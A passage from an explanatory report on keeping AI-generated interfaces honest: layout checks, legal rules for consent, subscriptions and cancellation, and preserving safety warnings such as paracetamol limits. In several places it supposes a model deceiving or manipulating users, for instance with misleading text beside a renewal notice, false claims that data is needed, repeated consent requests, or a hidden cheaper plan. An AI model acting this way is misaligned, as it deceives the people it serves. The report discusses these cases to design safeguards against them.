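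The 80% in the button check is an example, and the operator would have to choose and defend the actual figure. Even when two buttons are the same size, one can stand out more if it is bright green and the other is a thin outline, so the operator might also require the same style for both. The check for covered text addresses a known security weakness as well as a design fault. Radical Notion's *CWE-451* describes overlays that hide critical information, often as part of phishing attacks.

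If any check fails, the software discards the generated screen and shows a fixed fallback. For the plan picker, the fallback could be a plain list of plans with their prices and renewal terms, taken from the merchant's data, and the same two buttons for each plan. It contains no text from the model, and reviewers can approve it as they would any conventional page. If the fallback also fails on an unusual device, the application should show no trial button on that device.

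The operator can run the checks on its own server, on the user's device or on both. A check on the server can reject a bad screen before anyone sees it, but it relies on estimates of the user's display and text size. A check on the device uses the actual sizes but runs only after the screen has been drawn. That is still early enough if the trial button stays disabled until the check passes.

The evidence is against relying on instructions to produce good screens in place of checks, even though instructions alone would take less work. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build 90 websites, including meal planners and travel journals. Every site had at least one contrast failure, although 80 scored perfectly for working as requested. The agents mentioned accessibility in their readable reasoning in nearly half of cases, but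 none ran an accessibility check.

When the researchers repeated 24 of the builds with an instruction file that included scripts for checking contrast, the average rate of contrast violations fell from 12.53% to 3.98%. A more general accessibility file also helped, but it lowered the score for working functions by 19 points on average. Neither file made any site fully accessible. These were whole websites, which offer more opportunities for error than one plan picker, but an operator that must show every customer a legible price still cannot accept a 4% failure rate.

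Conklin, Capra and North (2026), in *Automating the Application of HCI Principles*, propose treating accessibility rules as hard constraints, so that the system rejects a faulty control before it reaches the user. They concede that generated interfaces, like those that people design, are hard to verify. Automated tests cover only part of accessibility. For *InterA11y*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that operates a page's controls as well as reading its code. It found only 79.0% of the errors in their evaluation, though that was more than the best comparable AI checker found. Simple measurements, such as the position of a price, are more dependable because what the software must look for can be specified exactly.

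### How a screen can pass and still mislead

The model could write "The renewal line below is a standard notice and does not apply to your account" directly above the locked offer. The renewal line would remain legible and uncovered, so the screen would pass every check in the table. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, written for developers of the open-source browser behind Chrome, advises against mixing trustworthy and untrustworthy content and recommends clearly marking off the untrustworthy part. For the plan picker, this means giving the offer its own panel or page without any generated text.

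Separation on the screen does not stop the model from writing the same sentence in the conversation before the offer opens. The operator could have another program search nearby messages for statements that contradict the notice, but that program has to interpret language, so it will be less reliable than a measurement of contrast.

Approved parts can also combine into a dark pattern. The basic A2UI catalogue includes tabs and pop-up windows, which are useful but can hide things. A model could show the premium plan on the first tab and the cheaper plans on the second, using only valid components. Placement rules help only a little because they govern only which parts can sit directly inside others. A TrialOffer restricted to a Column can still end up in a pop-up if the Column is inside one.

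The operator can reduce this risk by making the components larger. A single PlanComparison component could take a list of plans and give each the same space, so the model could no longer move one out of sight. But the model also couldn't arrange the plans to suit an unusual question. If the operator uses smaller components, it has to test a sample of their combinations for dark patterns.

Two buttons that sit side by side on a laptop may stack on a phone, unintentionally pushing the decline button below the bottom of the screen. Enlarged text may do the same on a bigger device. The operator should test each locked component at the narrowest width and largest text size it supports, and repeat the position checks on the actual device.

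Position and contrast don't matter to a blind user, and a screen can pass all four checks even if the screen reader announces the trial button before the price or leaves the price out. Browsers maintain a separate structure for screen readers that contains each element's name and role. The system in *When Interfaces Speak* takes a snapshot of this structure after rendering an interface. An operator could use such a snapshot to confirm that the renewal price comes before the trial button and that both have the approved wording.

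Checks can also go wrong because of timing, since A2UI is designed for streaming. The renderer starts drawing when the outermost part arrives, leaves placeholders for missing parts and may show a missing value as blank. A check run before the screen is complete could fail a good screen because its price hasn't arrived, or pass a bad one because the banner that will cover the renewal notice hasn't arrived.

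A2UI recommends that a renderer process all the messages in a list before it redraws the screen, but the model can send another list later and change a screen that has already passed its checks. The operator should keep the trial button disabled until the model has finished its turn, then run the checks, and repeat them after every later change. The MCP Apps specification similarly forbids templates from relying on partial data for critical operations.

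### What is left for the model

One objection to all these restrictions is that generation adds only decoration once the operator has fixed everything important. In Google's preference study, raters strongly preferred pages in free code to ordinary chatbot answers, which appears to support the objection. But Leviathan and colleagues did not test pages built from a catalogue, so their results do not show how much of that advantage a catalogue would lose.

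*Macaron-V1* (2026), a report on an AI model that builds interfaces among other tasks, describes catalogue formats as "verifiable and auditable but capped by the catalog". As a compromise, the model writes ordinary interface code using a curated set of parts, and may add raw page code when a task demands it. The surrounding software runs each action at once, asks the user to approve it, or sends it back to the assistant. These controls limit what a screen can do more than what it can show, so raw page code can still display a price in pale grey. An operator could use raw page code for the comparison and keep the trial offer fixed.

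For the plan picker, the loss is smaller than the objection suggests. A custom table helps a user who wants to compare plans by sports coverage and yearly cost, but a novel payment form would help them little. Chromium's guidance recommends familiar patterns in security-sensitive places because they help people recognise what they can trust.

Conklin and colleagues want generated interfaces to adapt to each user's abilities, for instance by enlarging targets, using plainer language or showing one step at a time. Locking an offer to a single wording and layout would deny this to the people who need it most. The operator can instead prepare approved variants and let the user or the model choose among them. Five layouts in ten languages make 50 versions, which a company can review, though it would have to review all 50 again whenever the terms change.

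The objection is stronger when the information itself could cause harm. A mortgage calculator that the model codes freely spends no money and deletes nothing, but a wrong formula could mislead someone by thousands. The operator can restrict the model to a catalogue of tested formulas and give up calculators that nobody foresaw, or it can allow free code and accept that nobody has checked the calculation.

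## Keeping consent, purchase and cancellation steps valid

A user who presses "Start free" in the plan picker may be both entering a contract for a subscription that will cost 14.99 a month and permitting the streaming company to use their viewing history, for instance to choose adverts. Both agreements must meet legal conditions, many of which depend on details of the screen, such as the words on the button, the state of a tick box and the position of the terms. A model that rearranges the screen can therefore invalidate an agreement without changing the plan or its price.

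### Consent to the use of data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Companies can process some data without consent, such as a card number that a contract requires. When they do rely on consent, it must meet all four conditions.

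Consent is freely given if the user can refuse without losing something that does not depend on that consent, so a trial button that works only after the user accepts advertising will usually fail this condition. Consent is specific if the user can choose separately for each purpose, which is impossible if a model merges "recommendations" and "advertising" into one box to save space. It is informed only if the user knows at least which company will use the data and why, and unambiguous only if the user takes an action that clearly means yes.

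The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the last condition in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people's browsing. The court held that leaving a tick in place is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent either, because consent must relate to the particular use of data. The company also had to tell entrants how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could read them.

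If a model generates a consent form with the box already ticked, the company has no valid consent, even from a user who would have ticked it themselves.

Regulators also compare the effort of accepting with that of refusing. In December 2021, France's data protection authority fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. In January 2023, a task force of EU data protection authorities reported that a large majority of them considered a banner unlawful if it had an accept button but no way to refuse on the same layer. A few disagreed because the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on cookies, does not mention a refuse button. For an operator working across the EU, offering both choices on the same layer is safer.

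The GDPR also gives the company two duties that continue after the first screen. It must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and it must be able to prove later that the person consented.

### How US courts read the actual screen

In the United States, disputes over sign-up screens often begin when a company tries to enforce terms the customer never opened, usually a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set out its test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). If the customer did not actually know the terms, they bind the customer only if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the customer did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

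The websites in *Berman* offered rewards such as gift cards. The notice of their terms was in tiny grey type among much larger and brighter elements, and its links were underlined but just as grey. It included the words "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", but did not state that pressing the "continue" button would count as agreeing. The company lost on both parts of the test because the notice was too hard to see and the click was too ambiguous to show agreement.

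In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a user signed up for a trial subscription to fitness classes through three consecutive screens. The first gave notice of the terms in small grey text, away from where the user typed and clicked. The second read "By signing up you agree", but its button read "Continue", so a user could not tell which click completed the sign-up. The third read "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", and nothing connected the two. The court found no agreement on any of the screens, and found the three notices insufficient even when taken together.

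*Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025) is the closest of the three to a generated interface. JustAnswer connects paying customers with experts, and people who had paid a small fee for an answer found that they had joined a monthly membership. They had seen different versions of the company's pages, so the court had to examine what each one saw. It found that no version bound its users to the terms, because the notices were too easy to miss or did not clearly tell users which action would bind them.

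In all three cases the court refused to enforce an arbitration clause, but it did not decide that the customers owed nothing for the service. Other US courts apply similar tests but sometimes reach different results on similar screens.

Judge Bybee, dissenting in *Chabolla*, objected that the majority made contracts depend on minor differences between websites and left companies uncertain. A company with a fixed page can respond to a ruling by correcting the page once, but if a model writes a new notice for each customer, the company faces that uncertainty again with every screen.

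### Buying and leaving a subscription

The EU is stricter about the button itself. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a button that places an order must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. Otherwise the contract does not bind the consumer. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, so a vague label is invalid even with a clear price beside it. In 2024 it applied the rule to a service the customer had to pay for only if a later condition was met. That reasoning probably extends to a free trial that becomes a paid plan unless the user cancels.

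Layout also affects how long customers have to change their minds. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract. In a 2023 case about a learning platform, the Court of Justice held that a trial that turns into a paid subscription carries this right only once, at the start, provided that the company clearly told the customer about the later charge. Otherwise, a new right to withdraw begins with the paid period. An interface that shows the renewal price in pale grey could therefore give the customer a second withdrawal period.

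The main US federal law on such trials is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The seller must clearly disclose all important terms before taking billing details, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

The first of these duties concerns the order of the screens as well as their content. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the act by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime, its subscription service. Days later, Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion, made up of $1.5 billion for refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty, without admitting wrongdoing. A model could repeat this mistake by generating one screen that collects card details and a second that discloses the renewal price, even if neither screen looks misleading on its own.

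The settlement also requires Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and the company can no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must also let customers cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up. In its complaint, the FTC had described a cancellation path of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

The FTC's cancellation rule is not in force. The rule, issued in October 2024, would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. In July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions, a federal appeals court struck it down because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition to begin a new rulemaking.

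States and cities have made their own cancellation rules (Williams, 2026, *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*). TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports that businesses in the city have had to make cancelling as easy as signing up since 1 October 2026. A company with one sign-up page and one cancellation page can compare them once, but if a model generates both pages for each customer, the result may differ from one customer to the next.

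According to Subscription Compass' *Free trial to paid subscription rules in the UK*, the UK government also plans to bring tighter rules into force in January 2027, and UK law treats a free trial that automatically becomes paid as a subscription contract. The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* cover customers' rights to cancel during cooling-off periods and when a trader has breached certain duties.

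### What the EU proposals would change

Article 20 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require a company to remind the customer and obtain their active acceptance before any free trial becomes a paid contract (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). Later articles cover reminders before automatic renewals and ways to end a contract.

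For the plan picker, the most important screen would then appear at the end of the trial. A user who overlooked the price on the first day and ignored the reminder would pay nothing. A badly generated sign-up screen would therefore do much less harm, but the operator would have one more screen to protect. If the model labelled the acceptance button "Keep watching", users could still agree to pay without realizing it, just a week later.

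Several proposals would change the rules on cookie consent. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the act's November 2026 package includes a directive that would amend the ePrivacy Directive as part of a simplification of consumer rules. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed a year earlier, would make a broader change by moving the rules on cookies and personal data into the GDPR. The European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, mentions one-click consent valid for six months and preferences saved in the browser or operating system. Consent would remain the main condition for reading data on a user's device. The Commission's text would also require a one-click way to refuse and stop a company from repeating a refused request for six months.

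Browser preferences would help most with generated interfaces, because the user would state a choice once, in a place the model cannot redesign. The digital rights network EDRi wants companies to be required to respect these preferences. Its position paper, *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), also calls for holding firms that supply consent banners accountable for manipulative templates. By the same logic, a developer that supplies a model for generating consent screens could share responsibility for them.

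### Three trial screens from one prompt

Suppose the operator has not locked the trial offer and a user asks, "Which plan has live football, and can I try it first?" The model might produce any of these three screens. In each case the request for a payment card comes afterwards, and cancelling is easy.

| Element | Version A | Version B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | "7 days free, then 14.99 a month until you cancel", in black above the button | The same sentence, in small pale grey type below the button | The same sentence, in black above the button |
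| Terms | "By pressing the button below, you agree to the Terms of Use", in black with a blue link | "By signing up, you agree to the Terms of Use", in pale grey below the button | "I agree to the Terms of Use", in black with a blue link |
| Button | "Start trial, then pay 14.99 a month" | "Continue" | "Start free trial" |
| Viewing history | An empty box: "Let StreamCo use my viewing history to choose adverts (optional)" | The same box, already ticked | No box, only the sentence "Starting the trial lets StreamCo use your viewing history to choose adverts" |

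The likely results are as follows.

| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR consent to adverts | Valid | Invalid, because the box was already ticked | Invalid, because starting a trial is not consent to adverts |
| Ninth Circuit test for the terms | The user is bound | The user is not bound: the notice is faint, and "signing up" does not match "Continue" | The user is probably not bound, because nothing connects the sentence to the button |
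| US disclosure and consent rules for subscriptions | Passes | Fails | Probably passes |
| EU order button | Probably passes | Fails | Fails, despite the clear price above the button |

Version A carries some legal risk because the EU directive allows only the prescribed words or an equivalent on the button, and a strict court might object to "Start trial" at the front of the label. The operator could avoid that objection by using the directive's own phrase.

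Most reviewers would catch a screen like Version B. Version C is more troublesome because it looks honest. Its price is in black and in the right place, so it would pass checks for contrast and position. An operator that measures only visibility would let it through, because its faults are a missing phrase in the terms, a missing box and the wrong words on a button.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who both live in Vienna, type the same prompt on the same evening. Ana gets version A and Ben gets version C. Both forget about the trial, and a week later the company charges each of them 14.99. Ana probably owes the money, but Ben probably does not, because there was no mention of payment on his button and the contract therefore does not bind him.

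If Ana and Ben lived in California, both would probably owe the 14.99. Ana's dispute would go to arbitration if the terms require it, while Ben could sue in court and perhaps join a class action.

The EU rule frees Ben from a charge he could plainly read about, which may seem unfair, but it provides certainty because a court does not have to ask what each customer noticed. Operators can benefit from that certainty too, since a fixed label satisfies the rule every time. If a model instead produced version C in 3% of a million EU sign-ups, the company would have 30,000 subscriptions it probably could not enforce, listed in its customer database alongside the valid ones.

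### Consent across several screens

In the examples so far, the user agrees on one screen. A model may instead spread the agreement over several screens and visits, which creates faults that nobody can see by looking at a single screen or visit.

The stated purpose of a consent request can change as the model rewords it. The first screen might ask to use viewing history "to recommend programmes", the second refer to "personalising your experience", and a settings page mention "relevant offers from partners". A user who agrees on the first screen has agreed to recommendations, but the company's database may record consent to "marketing" because the software treats all three phrases as the same request.

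A fixed consent screen with one approved sentence for each purpose prevents this, as long as the database stores the same purpose that the user read. However, the screen does not control what the assistant says before it appears. If the assistant falsely claims that it needs the user's viewing history to find live football, the user reaches an accurate consent screen with a false belief about what they would lose by refusing.

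The model may also drop an option. It could offer "Accept", "Refuse" and "Choose" on the first visit, then leave out "Refuse" on the second to make room for a picture. A fixed screen prevents this for the choice it contains, because all the buttons come from the same component. But it cannot restore a cheaper plan that the model left out of an earlier comparison. The user would then validly agree to the 14.99 plan without knowing that another would have suited them.

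The model can still open a fixed screen too often. A user who refuses advertising on Monday might see the same request on Tuesday and Wednesday, and eventually give in. The operator's server should store the refusal and block the screen for a set period. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that companies turned cookie consent into "an obstacle course", and that the resulting frustration became an argument against EU privacy law. The same could happen faster with generated requests, since a model can generate a new reason to ask each time.

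Withdrawal controls are harder to protect because people look for them long after the consent screen is gone. The model might put "Stop using my viewing history" in a side menu on one visit, and on the next show it only if the user types the right question. Someone who consented with one tap would then have to search for a way to withdraw consent, which the GDPR does not allow. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function that stays prominent and easy to reach for as long as a customer may withdraw from a contract. The operator should keep these controls in a permanent menu outside the generated part of the application and let the assistant open them on request.

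Small additions can also make cancellation difficult. A model might add a question about the user's reasons, then a discounted offer, then a reminder of what they will miss. Each screen is mild, but together they come close to the cancellation process that the FTC criticised at Amazon. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want the law to treat refusal or exit as deceptive by design if it is harder than acceptance, and to count friction that builds up across steps. Operators can apply that standard now by counting every screen and tap between the user's first request to cancel and the confirmation.

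### When a chat reply counts as agreement

The assistant might write, "The standard plan has live football and a free week. Shall I set it up and tailor your adverts?" The user replies, "Sounds good." If the assistant treats this as agreement to everything, it has taken one reply as consent to a purchase, the terms of use and the use of personal data for personalised adverts.

A typed reply can be valid consent under the GDPR, which accepts a clear statement as well as a click. The question it answers must cover one purpose, name the company and make refusing as easy as accepting. "Sounds good" does not show which of the two proposals the user meant, or whether they were only replying about the football. The EU rule on orders also applies when there is no button, because it requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge that they will have to pay. The user's reply did not do this, since the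 assistant never mentioned the 14.99 price.

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to treat the reply as a request to open the fixed screen, where the user sees the price and makes each choice separately. If the server accepts purchases and consent only from that screen, an assistant that misreads a casual remark will waste only a moment of the user's time.

This remedy does not work when the user has asked an agent to buy things without further approval. Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with that case. The law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that consumers would have to choose expressly, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, none, or only some based on their own criteria, such as a maximum price. They could change the setting at any time.

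Dolejš notes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that if the user chooses to confirm purchases, the agent must first show the key information, including the price and the merchant's identity. The company would also have to confirm the chosen setting on a durable medium, such as an email or PDF, that the consumer can store and reproduce unchanged. Dolejš adds that the rules would cover a system even if its user approves every purchase.

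Under full autonomy, the user's consent to later purchases depends mostly on the screen where they chose that setting. If a model generates this screen, it could have any of the faults described above, and one misleading label could affect hundreds of later purchases. The operator should fix this screen's design even more strictly than that of an ordinary checkout page, with the three options equally prominent and none selected in advance.

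If the company behind the agent receives any payment for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever autonomy setting the consumer had chosen. A plan picker operator that earns a commission on each streaming trial would therefore need to show a valid confirmation screen every time, even to users who had asked never to see one.

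## Keeping safety warnings and required disclosures on the screen

Safety warnings and other required disclosures need protection even when the user is not buying or agreeing to anything. If a generated screen leaves out a medicine's daily limit, someone could take an overdose, which a company cannot undo the way it can refund a subscription sold through a misleading screen. A check that catches a deleted warning can still miss one that the model has reworded or moved out of sight.

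### Five tests for a warning

A warning survives generation if it passes all five of these tests.

| Test | What must be true | How the operator can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The user's device can display the warning | Software looks for it on the rendered screen |
| Correctly worded | The text keeps every part of the approved message, and the exact words where a law fixes them | Software compares the text with the approved version |
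| Prominent | People notice it in normal use, without having to open or hover over anything | Automated checks of visibility and contrast, plus trials with users |
| Shown before the decision | It appears before people act on the information it qualifies | Software records the order in which parts appear |
| Understood | People who read it can work out what to do | Trials with users |

The last test is separate because people can read and even repeat a correct instruction without being able to follow it. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed pill bottle labels to 395 patients. Of those with low literacy, 70.7% could repeat "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 34.7% could show how many tablets that meant in a day.

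### "Clear and conspicuous" in US law

Many US laws and FTC orders require a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous". The definition varies a little, but the one in the FTC's guides on endorsements in advertising, revised in 2023, is typical. The disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and nothing else in the message may contradict it. On a website or in an app, it must also be unavoidable, which rules out a warning that appears only after a click.

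The FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, advises companies to disclose important terms before people decide to buy. It also warns against putting costs and certain health and safety information behind a link. It sets no minimum type size, because what ultimately matters is whether the information reaches consumers. The standard covers most of the five tests but seldom prescribes exact wording. A model may lawfully rephrase many disclosures, but the operator would then have to defend wording that nobody had tested with readers.

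Some sector rules are much stricter. An overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) can cause fatal liver damage. The US Food and Drug Administration sets the wording of the warning on packages sold without a prescription. The warning first names acetaminophen as an ingredient, then says "Severe liver damage may occur if you take" and lists three situations: exceeding the maximum number of tablets in 24 hours, which the manufacturer fills in, combining the product with other drugs that contain acetaminophen, and having three or more alcoholic drinks every day. The heading "Liver warning" must be in bold, and a separate rule sets the order of the panel's sections and a minimum type size of 6 points.

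This rule is very close to a locked component, but it applies to the manufacturer's labelling. It generally doesn't cover an assistant that answers a question about doses, so the assistant's operator can copy the official wording but isn't required by this rule to show it.

### A generated paracetamol calculator

Suppose someone in the UK with toothache asks an assistant, "When can I take more paracetamol?" The model writes a small calculator where the user enters how many tablets they have taken and when. The usual UK advice for adults is one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses and a maximum of eight tablets (4,000 mg) in that period. Some people need less, including some adults under 50 kg.

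The user has taken two tablets at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00. At midnight, four hours have passed since the last dose, so a calculator that checks only the interval will offer two more. That would make ten tablets, or 5,000 mg, in 16 hours.

The operator's approved warning reads, "Do not take more than 8 tablets (4,000 mg) in 24 hours. Count the paracetamol in other medicines, such as cold remedies." The model might place it in any of these ways.

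| Version | Present | Correctly worded | Prominent | Before the decision | Understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text directly above the dose | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Needs a trial |
| Full text in a collapsed tab called "More information" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail for anyone who leaves the tab closed |
| Full text in a tooltip, a note that appears when the pointer rests on a small "i" | Pass on a laptop, may fail on a phone | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail for anyone who never finds it |
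| A dashed line labelled "4 g" on a chart of the day's doses | Only the figure | Fail | Pass | Pass, if the chart is above the dose | Probably fail |

A program that searches the page's code for the approved sentence would accept both the collapsed tab and the tooltip, though both hide it. The tooltip may open on the developer's laptop but not on a phone, where there is no pointer to rest on the icon and the model may not have programmed a tap to open it. The chart label is easy to see, but it leaves out the 24 hours and the other medicines, and a person counting tablets may not know that 4 g means eight of them.

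The operator can hold back the plan picker's trial button until its checks have passed, but the calculator's user may act as soon as they read the dose. The dose and the warning should therefore be in one locked component that displays nothing until both are ready.

That component should also apply the limit itself. At midnight it would show "No more until 08:00", because the first two tablets stay in the 24-hour count until then. The user might forget to enter a cold remedy, and some cold remedy sachets contain 1,000 mg, so the component still needs the sentence about other medicines.

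Dose calculators can also count as medical devices in the EU and the UK, in which case the maker must show that they are safe before releasing them. It is hard to see how an operator could do that for a calculator that a model writes on request.

### Evidence that models drop warnings

Two 2025 studies measured whether models leave cautions and qualifications out of text answers, and how they word the ones they include. Neither study examined how these statements appear on a screen.

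Between 2022 and 2025, new AI models became much less likely to state that they were not medical professionals or not qualified to give medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from those years 500 common patient questions, each three times, and counted only explicit disclaimers of this kind. The rate fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Questions about medication safety and drug interactions, which would include the paracetamol question, had the lowest rate of the five subjects, at 2.5% across all years.

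Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful because their rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%. The average is that high because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to many answers.

Their count excluded advice to see a doctor, which makes a large difference. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, and this advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors on a sample of 240.

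The two results are compatible if models have stopped describing their own limits but still tell people to see a doctor. Neither study looked for a specific fact such as a daily maximum, and Reis and colleagues did not assess where in an answer the advice appeared.

How often models include disclaimers also depends on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but in only 14 of 50 answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included none in their answers to the image questions. Yet *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 60.0% to 96.9% of answers about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model. An operator that has tested its model's warnings in conversation therefore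 knows little about what warnings the same model will include in a calculator.

A model can also keep a statement but remove its conditions. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries dropped the quantity or group to which a finding applied, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial had found that the drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

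DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised in 26% to 73% of cases. For a set of medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim compared with summaries written by experts. Some of these changes, especially changes of tense, are harmless, so the rates overstate the number of misleading summaries. But dropping "in 24 hours" or "other medicines" from a paracetamol warning would matter a great deal.

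When the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad claim roughly doubled. The Claude models were an exception, and their output did not differ significantly from the originals. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Still, an operator should test an instruction to "keep all warnings accurate" on its own model before assuming it will help.

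The best evidence on prominence and timing comes from Google's AI Overviews, the widely used AI-written summaries above its search results. Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the summaries carried no disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner, which carried the same report, Google did not deny this, or that the disclaimers appeared below the advice in a smaller, lighter font. Under the five tests, such a disclaimer is present but fails on prominence and probably on timing.

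### Article 50 and a wholly generated screen

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to disclose certain uses of AI. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties but do not bind courts.

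Some duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and offers it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the company that uses the system professionally. An operator that builds its own assistant on a licensed model will usually be the provider, and it can also be the deployer.

Applied to a generated screen, the guidelines suggest the following.

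| Part of the screen | Likely duty |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant that the user is talking to | Tell the user that it is AI, at the latest when the interaction starts |
| Page code, button labels and small icons | No marking |
| A table that only arranges existing data | No marking |
| A paragraph of advice written by the model | A machine-readable mark, which software can detect |
| A generated picture of a tablet packet that looks like a real photograph | A machine-readable mark and a visible label |
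| Health information that only one user can see | No label for public-interest text, because the operator has not published it |

The paragraph of advice is the least certain entry. The guidelines exempt source code, including web page markup, and the model writes the paragraph inside that markup. But they exempt code because it is meant for a computer to interpret, and a person reads the paragraph, so the exemption probably does not cover it.

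Content that people consume immediately, as in a video game, may also be exempt from marking if nobody records or stores it, marking is not technically feasible, and users know that it comes from AI. A screen that disappears after one use appears to qualify, but an operator that keeps a copy of each screen for accountability probably cannot rely on the exemption.

One prominent notice to the user before the first interaction is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health and financial advice. Neither a line in the terms of use nor a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" counts. The notice must not sit beneath layers of menus, so it cannot go in a collapsed tab. Friedman (2026) adds in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* that the sparkle icons on many AI products do not always show which content is generated.

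Label placement matters when a screen mixes generated and fixed parts. If a banner over an entire dose calculator reads "AI-generated, may contain errors", users could reasonably doubt the paracetamol limit too, although a pharmacist may have approved it. The operator should attach the label to the generated panel and name the source of the limit beside the warning.

Article 50 does not require the limit on tablets, so a calculator could display a notice that it is AI, mark its text correctly and still offer the ninth and tenth tablets.

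### Do people stop reading warnings?

The guidelines themselves warn of "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking notices that appear too often. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated. If every generated screen carries a warning, users may stop noticing the one about paracetamol.

Experiments on computer security warnings support this concern. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling, but warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, measured behaviour in a three-week field experiment with warnings about phone app permissions.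 People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the design varied.

Medicine has a similar problem with the drug safety alerts that doctors see when prescribing. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable.

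But people heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome security warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, many of which were false alarms. This suggests that operators should reserve prominent warnings for real danger.

Models may not reliably show warnings where they are needed. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined whether disclaimers were more common in the cases where a model gave more potentially harmful answers. For DeepSeek R1 there was almost no correlation, so readers could infer little about the risk from a disclaimer. The operator should instead decide which topics and actions trigger a warning, and show general notices once per session.

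One possible advantage of generated interfaces is that a model could easily vary a warning's appearance. But a model free to choose any appearance would sometimes make the warning faint or place it badly. Designers can instead prepare and check several designs for the same locked text, then let the software rotate them.

### Adapting a warning to the reader

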